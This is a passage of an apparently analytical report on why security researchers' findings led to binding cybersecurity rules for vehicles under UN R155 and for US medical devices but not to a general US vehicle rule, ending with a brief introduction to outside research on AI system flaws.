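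The result depends heavily on how the manufacturer rates each risk. Huq and colleagues rated the examples in Annex 5 with a common scoring method. They gave false messages on the internal network the highest score for damage, but the lowest scores for the number of people affected and for how easily an attacker could discover, carry out or repeat the attack, so the total risk came out as low. A manufacturer that scored its own car this way could defend the result, and the authority might then spend little time testing for false messages, which were the final stage of the Jeep attack.

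### The industry standard and the rule on updates

Manufacturers generally look for best practice in ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Experts drafted the standard while the task force was writing R155, and the two groups knew each other's work. OICA and CLEPA presented an overview of it to the task force in May 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Cybersecurity and Software Updates*.

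R155 mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge an authority's staff should have, and companies may use other methods. However, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that R155's requirements map closely onto the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 updated its interpretation document in June 2022 to match the standard's final version. A proposal the next year, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), added a reference to ISO/PAS 5112, which covers how to audit a company against the standard.

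WP.29 adopted a companion rule, UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), for software updates. Type approval certifies a vehicle as it is on the day of approval, but an update years later can change how the vehicle brakes or steers. R156 requires manufacturers to run a certified software update management system, which the approval authority must reassess at least every three years, as the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains.

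Niikuni's talk describes how Japan planned to apply this. A manufacturer that wants to update steering software must apply to the government, which allows the update only if the car will still meet the steering safety standard. The approval requirement slows some updates but gives manufacturers a clear legal basis for repairing cars over the air.

### What happened when the rule took effect

The European Union made R155 compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. Japan planned to apply the regulation as soon as it entered into force, and South Korea planned to start with a national guideline. Together, the three produced about 32 million vehicles in 2018, just over a third of the world's total, according to a UN statement in Forensic Magazine's *UN Regulations on Cybersecurity Pave Way for Connected Vehicles*.

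The 2024 date was harder for manufacturers to meet because it applied to models they had designed before the rule existed. R155 therefore relaxed two requirements for types first approved before July 2024. A company that could not have developed such a type under a certified system only had to show that it had considered cybersecurity adequately. It could also use a different protection where a listed one was technically impossible to add.

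Some manufacturers stopped selling old models anyway. In 2024, Porsche ended EU sales of the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman because their electronics did not meet the new rules, though it went on selling the petrol Macan in the United States. These designs were ageing, which limited Porsche's loss, but a cybersecurity rule had still taken well-known cars off the EU market without anyone having to hack them first.

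The rule has since expanded to other vehicles. Motorcycle makers asked WP.29 in 2019 to exclude motorcycles, but the current text covers those with at least one electronic control unit and makes similar allowances for types first approved before July 2029. Like Section 524B, R155 does little for products sold before it applied, so a car registered in 2019 may stay on the road for many years without ever meeting its requirements.

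### Flaws that approval has not prevented

Researchers have continued to find serious flaws. In November 2024 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah broke into a Subaru employee website that let them locate, unlock and start cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day. In July 2025 the security company PCA Cyber Security described Bluetooth flaws that it had used to take over entertainment units from Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Škoda. PCA did not show that an attacker could then control the brakes or steering.

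These cases do not prove that R155 has failed, because many of the affected cars were older than the rule and no regulation can remove every software error. The Subaru case does show the limits of testing a sample car. The attackers never touched a car's own software, because the website could already send commands to the car. Manufacturers must assess the risk of break-ins to their servers, which Annex 5 lists, but the regulation's compulsory test is of a vehicle.

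The NIS Cooperation Group, in which EU governments work together on cybersecurity, published a broader assessment in January 2026. Its members examined 107 risks to connected and automated vehicles and rated 14 as top risks. They found that EU type approval addresses many of these risks but not all. They also found that research and recorded incidents clearly show that cars can be hacked in several ways, and that attackers can take complete control of a car remotely.

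Some of the gaps concern a danger that the task force had hardly considered. R155 treats the manufacturer and its suppliers as defenders, but the NIS Cooperation Group worried that a supplier's own government might force it to build in hidden functions. Such a supplier already has authorised access to the car and could deliver malicious code in a normal update, bypassing many of the protections R155 requires. The group recommended that governments be able to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. That is a trade and security measure, and a vehicle inspector probably could not provide the same protection.

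### Does R155 only check paperwork?

The authority verifies most of the requirements "by means of document checks", and the regulation sets few minimum protections. Manufacturers also estimate their own risks, as Hospira and Fiat Chrysler had done.

Handley defended the approach in June 2019, telling the working party that the task force was trying to set up a systematic way of managing security, not to specify technical solutions or list every risk. This approach makes sense because cars differ greatly in design, and a fixed list of protections would soon be out of date. WP.29 also changes its rules slowly. Its second amendment to R155, which only improved the explanations and examples for one kind of threat, came in 2024, more than three years after the regulation took effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

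A car can also pass every test on the day of approval and become vulnerable a month later, when someone finds a flaw in one of its components. The rules on monitoring and annual reports cover flaws found after approval, which a list of required protections would not. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, describes R155 and R156 as extending type approval into a form of continuous market surveillance. If GM had had a duty in 2010 to respond within a reasonable time, it would have found it much harder to take over four years to repair the Impala.

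The regulation's weakness is that it depends heavily on the people doing the checking. Niikuni said in 2019 that, because the draft contained no technical criteria, it set requirements for the competence of the testing organisations instead. Other countries must accept an authority's approvals even if it is less skilled or less strict than their own.

R155 has a procedure to reduce this danger. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must send the other authorities a description of its methods and minimum standards, and they have 14 days to comment. Unresolved disagreements go to a WP.29 working party. Italy's description, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, 2022), is dated 29 July 2022, the month the EU began to require approvals. Authorities have also held workshops to compare their practice. But they exchange approval files through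 a secure database and must keep manufacturers' trade secrets confidential, so an outside researcher cannot read a car's risk assessment and check whether the manufacturer took a known attack seriously.

China's compulsory standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like the UN regulation, it requires a cybersecurity management system, but it adds specific technical requirements and test methods. This seems sensible, because although process rules are better at dealing with flaws nobody has thought of yet, a few fixed tests would catch known mistakes with little effort, such as an open port or a gateway that accepts unsigned software. However, companies might design for the tests and neglect everything else.

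### The changes under discussion in 2026

Several proposals before WP.29 address problems that appeared once authorities began using the rule. The most important concerns the certificate and the vehicle approval, which may come from different countries. Germany reported a case where this caused difficulties with both assessment and enforcement. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain proposed requiring the same authority to issue both, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

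This would make it clear which authority is responsible for a company. It would also be disruptive, because one management system covers a whole manufacturer, and some manufacturers get approvals from several authorities. In a paper submitted in April, Britain suggested a milder short-term solution, in which authorities would accept one another's certificates voluntarily and exchange more information, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

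Another proposal would reduce the work for companies that convert vehicles. Manufacturers would not need a further assessment for ordinary household or business equipment that draws only power from the vehicle, if it was unmodified and met the cybersecurity rules that already applied to it. A refrigerator in a camper van would presumably qualify.

Britain has also pointed out a gap in how R155 covers self-driving vehicles. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a company that operates a fleet of driverless taxis is a customer rather than a supplier. Attackers who broke into the operator's computers might be able to send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. Britain wants manufacturers to identify this risk and tell operators what minimum security they need.

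The 2019 dispute about old cars has also returned. R155 requires a manufacturer's management system to cover its vehicles until the last one is off the road. In May 2026 Germany asked on what legal basis UN regulations can impose duties after a model has gone out of production, which authority those duties concern, and what should happen to vehicles still on the road if their manufacturer has gone out of business.

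## 2015–2026: why the United States has no equivalent rule for cars

US officials took part in the task force that wrote R155, and much of the research its members knew about was American. But the United States has no general cybersecurity rule for cars, and in 2026 its regulator, NHTSA, was not preparing one. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, lists 14 final rules removing obsolete text from US vehicle regulations and four proposals to relax standards for self-driving cars, but no cybersecurity standard. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the new requirements NHTSA was working on concerned how self-driving cars behave on the road.

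### Senator Markey's questions

Edward Markey, who had co-signed the 2011 letter about wireless medical devices, was a senator by the time Miller and Valasek attacked the Prius and the Ford Escape in 2013. That December he wrote to 20 carmakers to ask how they protected their cars against hacking and what they did with drivers' data. Sixteen answered, and he published the results in February 2015 as *Tracking & Hacking*.

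Nearly all new cars had wireless connections that an attacker might use, and most of the companies were unaware of past hacking incidents or unable to report on them. Only two of the 16 companies could detect and respond to an attack in real time, according to *Sens. Blumenthal, Markey Introduce Legislation to Protect Drivers*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Real-time detection was a demanding test for 2014, but the companies were describing themselves to a senator and had good reason to mention any such ability.

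### The bills and where they stopped

Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Security and Privacy in Your Car (SPY Car) Act on 21 July 2015, the day Wired published its article about the Jeep. The bill grew out of Markey's existing interest in the subject, not out of the article, as Chemical Facility Security News' *S 1806 Introduced* (2015) pointed out.

The SPY Car Act of 2015 would have required NHTSA to write binding security standards for all new cars. Manufacturers would have had to protect every entry point, separate critical software from the rest, test for weaknesses and build cars that could detect and stop an attack. A "cyber dashboard" would have shown buyers how far each model went beyond the minimum.

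| Introduced | Bill | Cars covered | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | SPY Car Act | All new cars | Senate committee, no vote |
| November 2015 | SPY Car Study Act | None (it ordered a study) | House subcommittee, no vote |
| March 2017 | SPY Car Act, second attempt | All new cars | Senate committee, no vote |
| July 2017 | SELF DRIVE Act | Partly and highly automated cars | Passed the House |
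| July 2019 | SPY Car Act, third attempt | All new cars | Senate committee, no vote |
| February 2026 | SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Cars that can drive themselves | Passed a House subcommittee |

The first SPY Car Act had two sponsors, both Democrats (LegiScan, *SPY Car Act of 2015*, 2015), while Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee received the bill the day it was introduced and took no further action. Even the November bill, which would only have required NHTSA to study what standards were needed, died in committee (LegiScan, *SPY Car Study Act of 2015*, 2015).

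In October 2015, the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee considered a draft bill that would have fined people up to $100,000 for accessing a car's electronic systems without authorisation, with no exception for research. The Federal Trade Commission objected that this would discourage people from looking for flaws, and the draft went no further.

#### Cybersecurity inside the self-driving bills

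The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 without a recorded vote. It would have barred companies from selling an automated car without a written cybersecurity plan. A similar Senate bill got through committee but never reached a floor vote, because several Democrats objected that it would put unproven self-driving cars on the road with too few safeguards. They included Markey and Blumenthal, the sponsors of the SPY Car Act, who therefore helped to stop the bill that came closest to creating a federal rule on car cybersecurity.

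The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* would require a company to have a "safety case" before selling a self-driving car. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It would include a cybersecurity plan with a policy for detecting and responding to attacks, a process for finding and reducing foreseeable risks, and measures such as intrusion detection. The plan would not have to cover outside researchers, and NHTSA would see the safety case only if it asked. A car that needs a driver at all times, like the 2014 Jeep, would not need a cybersecurity plan.

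The subcommittee vote on 10 February 2026 was 12 to 11. Representative Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, had withdrawn her support and voted no, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. Much of the dispute was about whether federal law should override state laws on self-driving cars. An industry group representing Waymo and other companies supported the bill and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) noted that a Waymo car had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica the month before the vote.

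At least one group, the independent truckers' association OOIDA, criticised the cybersecurity provisions. It complained that companies would not have to disclose break-ins or suspend operations after one, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*.

By mid-July, Congress had still not passed this or any other law setting safety standards for automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* reported that this less disputed bill passed committee 48 to 1 and was then due to be added to a large highway bill. *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) describes the delays to the highway bill, which Congress was still negotiating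 in September. Covington's summary of the Modernization Act mentions regular reviews of the safety standards and a study of recall repair rates, but not cybersecurity.

### Voluntary measures and recalls

Carmakers formed the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC) in August 2015, the month after the Jeep recall, though they had been planning it since 2014. A company that finds a weakness in a supplier's part can use the center to privately warn others that use the part. NHTSA encouraged carmakers to join but had no incentive to offer comparable to the FDA's relief from reporting.

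NHTSA published its own cybersecurity best practices in October 2016 and updated them in September 2022 as *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*. Both editions advised companies to set up a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. In the notice announcing the 2022 edition, NHTSA stressed that the practices "remain voluntary and non-binding".

A carmaker can ignore this advice and sell a car without a regulator reviewing it first, whereas a device maker that ignored the FDA's advice still had to get past a reviewer.

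NHTSA has more power after a car is sold. In a 2016 bulletin, the agency warned companies that it might treat a vulnerability as a safety defect, and so require a recall, if the vulnerability gave an attacker remote access to a car's critical systems. By then, Fiat Chrysler had recalled about 7,800 more Jeeps over a similar flaw in a different entertainment unit.

### A binding rule about where the technology comes from

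The United States does have one binding federal rule on the security of connected cars. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a regulation restricting technology linked to China or Russia. It covers self-driving software and the parts that connect a car to the outside world, such as cellular and Bluetooth modules. The restrictions start with model year 2027 for software and generally with model year 2030 for hardware.

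The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* cites, in its summary, risks to national security from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries as the reason for the rule. The concern is that a foreign government could give orders to a car's manufacturer or supplier, whereas Halperin, Checkoway, Miller and the other researchers had studied outsiders who exploit mistakes.

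The rule does not require the software to be secure. The Jeep's entertainment unit came from Harman, an American company. A carmaker could sell an identical unit today, with the same flaws, as long as nothing in it had a prohibited link to China or Russia.

Congress may soon turn this rule into a statute and widen it. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the Connected Vehicle Security Act in July 2026. Its version would also ban cars from any manufacturer more than 15 percent owned by Chinese entities, and senators disagreed over whether this would apply to European companies (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026). In December, members of both chambers announced an agreement on the bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). They mainly discussed jobs, Chinese subsidies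 and the data that cars collect. The House could vote in the week of 7 December, according to EconoTimes (*Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*, 2026).

Research may have contributed indirectly. EconoTimes reports that a Senate committee's findings mention remote access and control of cars, a danger few people would have taken seriously before 2010. But the leaders of this agreement included Dingell, who voted against the SELF DRIVE Act in February, and Republicans who call Chinese cars a threat to American industry. No bill based on the researchers' findings had such a coalition.

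### Why no general rule followed

Because carmakers in the United States certify their own cars, no official can hold a car model back until the company supplies a risk assessment or a disclosure plan. Self-certification also makes R155 hard to copy. By law, NHTSA must state its standards in objective terms, so that a company can test its own car and know whether it passes. R155 depends instead on the judgement of an approval authority, which the United States does not have for cars.

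NHTSA could still have written a narrower standard. A pass-or-fail test could check whether a gateway chip accepts unsigned software, and China's standard already includes technical tests. Self-certification is therefore a much better explanation for why the United States has no equivalent of R155 than for why it has no rule at all.

NHTSA's power to order recalls probably made a rule seem less urgent. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* quotes NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, calling the US system "elegant and effective" because companies can introduce new technology without prior approval, while the agency can recall anything unsafe, whether or not a standard covers it. The Jeep recall supported this view. But the FDA still asked Congress for more power, even though it could also order recalls.

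Recalls are also less dependable when the danger comes from criminals. In 2023, state attorneys general asked NHTSA to make Hyundai and Kia recall millions of cars that lacked immobilisers and that thieves had learned to start with a USB plug. NHTSA declined, even though it had linked the thefts to eight deaths. It said that the federal standard does not require an immobiliser and was not written with this kind of break-in in mind.

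Disputes over self-driving cars blocked the bills of 2017 and 2026, but they don't explain why the SPY Car Act failed three times on its own. Linking cybersecurity to self-driving cars may even have helped, since the House approved a cybersecurity requirement only when it was part of a bill that the industry wanted for other reasons.

Since 2022, R155 has reduced the need for an American rule, because a company that sells the same design in Europe has to meet the regulation anyway. But it does not protect Americans who drive models sold in North America but not in the EU, as happened with the petrol Macan. R155 also came too late to explain why Congress did nothing in 2015.

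NHTSA might not have produced a rule quickly even if Congress had ordered one. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress told the agency to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 it had finished six, all of them late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA completed another of the 22, on rear seat belt reminders, in early 2025, but in April 2026 it postponed the deadline for carmakers to September 2028. The agency's staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, and an executive order now requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one.

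Weak support for the SPY Car Act seems to me the most important of these causes. Congress can work around self-certification and an overloaded agency if enough members want to, as the Chinese car bill shows. In 2015, two senators from the minority party wanted a standard, and the Jeep recall had just shown that NHTSA could act without one.

### Has the voluntary approach worked?

There is a reasonable case for relying on guidance instead of a binding rule. Nobody has publicly reported an injury from a malicious remote attack on a moving car. Carmakers that had no way to receive a researcher's report in 2014 now run disclosure programmes, and many can fix their cars' software over the air. Guidance is also easier to revise than a regulation. The 2022 edition of NHTSA's guidance refers to ISO/SAE 21434, a standard published only the year before. If NHTSA had rushed out a standard after the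 Jeep recall, companies might still be certifying their cars against the weaknesses known in 2015.

But a lack of known victims is weak evidence that cars are secure, as it was for pacemakers. Carmakers' more recent improvements may also owe as much to R155 as to American advice. OOIDA points to a less encouraging case, the electronic devices that record truckers' working hours. Manufacturers certified these themselves, without outside checks, and researchers later documented vulnerabilities in some of them.

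The larger difficulty is that outsiders can't tell which companies follow the advice. Markey could count two companies out of 16 because he was a senator and they answered his letter. Neither NHTSA nor Congress requires carmakers to answer the same questions today, and a buyer comparing two cars has no cyber dashboard. The voluntary approach has probably worked well enough for large companies that sell worldwide and have a reputation to protect, but there is very little evidence either way for the rest.

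## Which conditions turned findings into rules

Officials in both Geneva and Washington knew about the Jeep attack. A binding regulation followed in Europe, Japan and other markets, but not in the United States, so the quality of the research can't explain the difference. The table compares seven conditions that might have mattered in four cases: US medical devices, vehicles under UN rules, vehicles in the United States, and the Megamos immobiliser research, which an English court kept out of print for two years.

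| Condition | US medical devices (binding) | UN vehicles (binding) | US vehicles (not binding) | Megamos (suppressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable demonstration of physical harm on a named product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: theft, not injury |
| Safety agency that can refuse a sale | Yes | Yes | No, it acts after sale | Played no part |
| Neutral channel for reports | Yes, mainly from 2013 | Little used | Little used | Not used |
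| Legal protection for researchers | Mostly after the main findings | Mostly after the main findings | Mostly after the main findings | No |
| Known fix, and a requirement an assessor can check | Yes | Yes, though much depends on judgement | Fix known, no requirement | Partial fix, no requirement |
| Political carrier | Audit, ransomware, spending law | Automated driving, ransomware | Weak | None |
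| Industry interest in one common rule | Unclear | Strong | Weak | None |

A political carrier is an event or bill that brings attention or votes to a proposal, often for unrelated reasons. Examples are an audit, a real attack, or a spending bill Congress has to pass.

### The power to refuse a sale, and a political carrier

Only these two conditions clearly separate the binding cases from the others.

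When regulators can refuse a sale, the company has to bring its evidence to the FDA or to an approval authority. NHTSA, by contrast, has to make its own case after the car is sold. After Congress passed Section 524B, the head of MedSec, the company that had found the St. Jude flaws, told MedTech Dive that the FDA was not asking for much that was new but had "a better leverage point to say no". Before the law, the agency had to connect each cybersecurity concern to safety and effectiveness, a Medtronic policy director told RAPS (2025).

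The power to review devices before sale was not enough on its own, because the FDA had held it since 1976. In February 2020, Rapid7's *Hackers on the Hill slides and recap on cybersecurity policy* still listed the FDA and NHTSA together as agencies that had issued voluntary guidance. Less than three years later, after ransomware had hit hospitals, Congress passed a statute on medical device security as part of a large spending bill. Kevin Fu, who once led device security at the FDA, could then tell carmakers in *What Vehicle Security Can Learn from Medical Device Security* that only medical device security is "written into U.S. statute".

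Security requirements can be added to laws or regulatory work that began for reasons unrelated to hacking. The European Union rewrote its medical device law in 2017, following a scandal over defective breast implants. The new law also required manufacturers to manage information security and protect devices against unauthorised access, according to Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. In Geneva, the UN forum added security requirements through its existing work on automated driving. The forum could also rely on laws already in place, since EU law gives its technical standards real force (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, 2017).

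Industry's interest in a common rule helps explain why the UN acted and the United States did not. Building a separate version of one car model for a market with different rules can cost as much as $50 million, according to *Tempting the Fate of the furious*, and some manufacturers leave such markets instead. A company that sells in dozens of countries may therefore want one shared rule, even if it would have preferred none. In the United States, the same companies dealt with a single national regulator that had no binding requirements, so a rule would not have saved them this expense.

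They also had respectable arguments on their side. In *Addressing New Challenges in Automotive Cybersecurity*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Watney and Draffin (2018) warned that too much regulation could delay safer cars and advised against forcing cybersecurity through the traditional federal vehicle standards.

The device law passed without any clear campaign for it by manufacturers, so industry's interest may help without being necessary.

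### Demonstrations and known fixes

All four cases had a working attack on a real product, so a demonstration can't explain why only two led to rules, though it may still be necessary. Anderson observes that safety rules usually follow accidents or scandals. For example, the US government created its aviation regulator after a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Hackers are not known to have harmed any pump users or drivers, so the researchers' demonstrations seem to have taken the place of an accident.

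Demonstrated hacks may even have done more than real deaths to prompt regulators to act. Anderson estimates that ordinary accidents with infusion pumps kill several thousand Americans a year. Confusing controls are one cause. On two pumps sold under the same model name, nurses had to press different keys to raise the dose. The FDA issued no warnings about these design problems, but it told hospitals to stop using the Symbiq pump because it could be hacked, although no hacker had used it to hurt anyone. Anderson attributes this difference to people's strong sensitivity to hostile intent. A better reason to treat the two dangers differently is that an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that would happen by chance only one time in a million.

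Naming the product probably matters too, judging by the Jeep and Impala cases. The Center for Democracy & Technology likewise contrasted the Jeep recall with similar academic findings that "were not acted upon" in a filing on copyright law.

A demonstration also helps only if other people can repeat it. In the 2019 DEF CON talk *Ethics Village*, the FDA's Suzanne Schwartz described disputes between researchers and manufacturers over whether a flaw existed and, more often, what it could do to a patient. Some lasted months, and a few lasted a year and a half or longer. During that time, the agency could hardly tell hospitals what to do.

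Engineers usually knew how to fix the flaws. They had known for decades how to authenticate a command or verify that software came from the right company, but writing this down as something an assessor could check took longer. The engineering society SAE published a guide, SAE J3061, in early 2016, and it led to the present industry standard. *Secure Automotive Software* names the 2010 and 2011 attacks on the Impala among the motives for the guide. Medical device companies wrote their own standards because the FDA's guidance did not match how they designed products, according to research summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Medical Devices* (2022). American carmakers also have such standards, but no official has to check whether they follow them.

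Even a compulsory check may be shallow. Anderson estimated that the FDA spent about half a day of engineering effort on each device, all of it on documents. A badly designed requirement can also do harm. Leverett and colleagues describe a US rule that demanded security controls at power stations able to restart without help from the grid. The operators could not pass the cost on to customers, so some plant managers removed the diesel generators that made such a restart possible.

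### Channels for reports and legal protection

These two conditions mainly affect how many findings reach officials. They can't explain why the UN regulated cars and the United States did not, because both had the same research.

ICS-CERT, the government's coordinator, clearly helped with medical devices. Schwartz said her office had no experience with security flaws in 2013 and worked through the first large set of them with ICS-CERT. In the Megamos case, a coordinator might have relayed the researchers' warning beyond the chip maker to Volkswagen.

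Weak legal protection leaves gaps in research that are hard to see afterwards. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Sarah Knopf, who was considering an implant for chronic pain, wanted her husband, a security researcher, to hack it first. Before the copyright exemption took effect in October 2016, he could do little without risking a lawsuit. Still, even without the injunction, the Megamos team's findings might well not have led to a new rule, because nobody in power was seeking one.

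### Where the time went

Both routes took years. The table counts calendar months, starting with the defibrillator study for devices and the Jeep attack for vehicles.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| **Medical devices** | |
| Defibrillator study (May 2008) to the lawmakers' letter (August 2011) | 39 |
| Letter to the release of the audit (September 2012) | 13 |
| Audit to the FDA's draft guidance (June 2013) | 9 |
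| Draft guidance to the FDA's action plan (April 2018) | 58 |
| Action plan to the PATCH Act (March 2022) | 47 |
| PATCH Act to Section 524B (December 2022) | 9 |
| **Total** | **175** |
| **UN vehicles** | |
| Jeep attack (July 2015) to the creation of the task force (November 2016) | 16 |
| Task force to its draft regulation (November 2018) | 24 |
| Draft to adoption (June 2020) | 19 |
| **Total** | **59** |

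The defibrillator study came out 14 years and 7 months before the statute. Radcliffe gave his pump talk in the same month as the lawmakers' letter, 13 months before the audit and 22 months before the draft guidance.

Writing the guidance was quick compared with the rest of the process. Schwartz ran emergency preparedness at the FDA's device centre in 2013, when two researchers reported several hundred vulnerabilities. "This blindsided us," she said. By her account, the FDA then wrote and released the draft in about six weeks. It came out on 14 June, so the work would have started in early May, seven months after the audit was published. If her memory is right, the audit gave the FDA a reason to act, but the researchers' findings prompted it to start writing. She was speaking to an audience of hackers, who would have liked this account, but it doesn't flatter her agency.

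The two longest stages, 105 of the 175 months, came after the FDA had accepted that deliberate attacks were a real danger. It spent the first of these mainly on voluntary measures. Some of this time was useful. The FDA's 2016 draft guidance on devices already in use asked manufacturers to assess a flaw, reduce the risk and tell customers within 30 days. According to Schwartz, researchers who had watched other industries told the agency that companies would not meet this deadline, so the final version gave companies more time for the fix. But the FDA was also slow. In August 2019, Schwartz hoped to reissue the guidance on new products by the end of that year, but the final version did not appear until September 2023.

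For vehicles, drafting, negotiation and a trial took 43 of the 59 months between the Jeep attack and the UN vote. The task force delivered its work in 2018, as Guichard had reported it planned to, but governments took another 19 months to agree. Counting from the Jeep attack also understates the delay, because Checkoway and colleagues had described remote attacks in 2011, nine years before the vote. The rule applied to all new cars in the EU only from July 2024, nine years after the Jeep attack, while Section 524B took effect three months after it became law.

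Delays like these are much older than software. *Tempting the Fate of the furious* compares cars with steamboats. In 1817, after an explosion had killed 12 people, a British parliamentary committee recommended inspecting boilers' safety valves, but Parliament was slow to act.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

The researchers may have mattered less than this history suggests. Ransomware, automated driving and trade might have led to the rules anyway, with the researchers supplying only examples and technical detail.

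According to a history of Section 524B by the consultancy USDM, WannaCry and the flaws in shared software exposed how vulnerable medical devices had become. Schwartz said the FDA learned from WannaCry why hospitals need to know which components their devices contain. In Geneva, the cybersecurity task force reported to a group on intelligent transport and automated driving. By August 2017 the UN forum had adopted rules on remote-control parking and was drafting others for automated lane changes, according to Guichard. Officials approving automated steering would eventually have asked whether attackers could take control of it.

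Trade gave carmakers a reason to accept binding requirements. Anderson adds another cause, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. After the cheating came to light in 2015, European officials were less willing to believe carmakers' claims about their own software.

Ransomware may have helped bring about the final requirements, but it can't have started the process that led to them. When WannaCry struck in May 2017, GAO had already audited the FDA, the FDA had published its guidance on both new and existing devices, and the UN task force had been at work for months. Besides WannaCry, USDM lists flaws in shared software, but outside researchers found those flaws, so they are not really a separate cause from independent research.

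WannaCry and enthusiasm for self-driving cars also affected politics in the United States, but no general rule for cars followed there, so these forces were not enough by themselves. Trade is harder to rule out as a cause, because the United States had not joined the agreement that made a common rule valuable to carmakers.

For cars, the rival explanation is about as good as the one that starts with the researchers, because the UN forum would probably have written some cybersecurity rule during the 2020s as part of its work on automated driving. The rival explanation is much weaker for medical devices. Ransomware alone would more likely have led to rules about patches and hospital networks than to a requirement that pumps verify the source of commands. It also would not obviously have led Congress to require a plan for handling outsiders' reports. Supplying the content of a law is also a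 large contribution, since the content determines what companies have to do.

### Evidence from another regulator

A larger sample exists for the separate question of how often findings lead an agency to enforce existing laws. In *The FTC and Independent Reverse Engineering*, Specter and Sellars examined 102 privacy and security cases that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought between January 2017 and July 2024. They read each complaint and searched the news to find out how the agency had learned of the problem. In 33.7 percent of the cases, at least one charge began with independent research.

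*Software Screws Around, Reverse Engineering Finds Out* (2025), the abstract of a ShmooCon talk, concludes that independent researchers are an important partner of the regulator. Its definition of independent research is broad enough to include journalism, and journalists were the most common source, far ahead of academics.

Buyers can't easily judge how secure a product is, even after years of use, so somebody else has to test it. The FTC figures, like the experience with devices and cars, suggest that officials can use a finding fairly quickly when they already have the power to act on it. The figures don't show that findings lead to new powers.

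### What four cases cannot prove

The table includes two of these cases because they ended in binding rules and the other two because they did not. Other industries may have had the same conditions but a different result, and a table of cases chosen by outcome would miss them.

With seven conditions and only four cases, many explanations fit. A political carrier and the power to refuse sales distinguish the cases that led to binding rules from those that didn't, but so would anything else that device regulation and the UN system share. The two vehicle cases also rest on the same research, so they are not independent. Megamos is hard to compare with the other cases because the dispute was about publication, and nobody had proposed a safety rule for a court to block.

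The bill that makes a requirement law is especially easy to identify in hindsight, because every such requirement passes in some bill. In June 2022, the FDA's user fee bill looked like the one that would include device cybersecurity requirements, and a careful observer would have had trouble predicting that they would pass in December's spending law instead.

First-hand accounts are more useful for establishing the sequence of events than their causes. Savage (2016), who had led some of the research himself, said in *Modern Automotive Vulnerabilities* that research had "transformed our understanding of automobiles". Schwartz, who had built the FDA's relationship with I Am The Cavalry, told her audience that the group had had a major impact on the agency's work. Both are probably right, but neither was in a good position to say what would have happened without the research or the group.

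A better test would be to list every type of product that researchers had publicly hacked by, say, 2015, and record which types later came under binding rules. Without that test, the seven conditions are more useful for identifying what a newer field such as AI lacks than for predicting whether it will come under binding rules.

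## 2023–2026: outside research on AI systems and where its findings go

In 2023, researchers at Google found a way to make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They told OpenAI privately, waited 90 days and then published, according to Cattell and colleagues. Coordinated disclosure suited this finding better than it suits many others about AI systems, because this one concerned a single company's product and the researchers could show exactly what they had done.

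An AI flaw is unintended or harmful behaviour of an AI system, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. A chatbot that shows one customer another customer's messages has a vulnerability. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in reply to an honest question also has a flaw, because the person may be hurt even though nobody attacked the system.

### How an AI flaw differs from a pump's

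Jay Radcliffe's insulin pump carried out commands from any source, so one demonstration was enough to show the flaw, and anyone with the same pump model could check it. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth.

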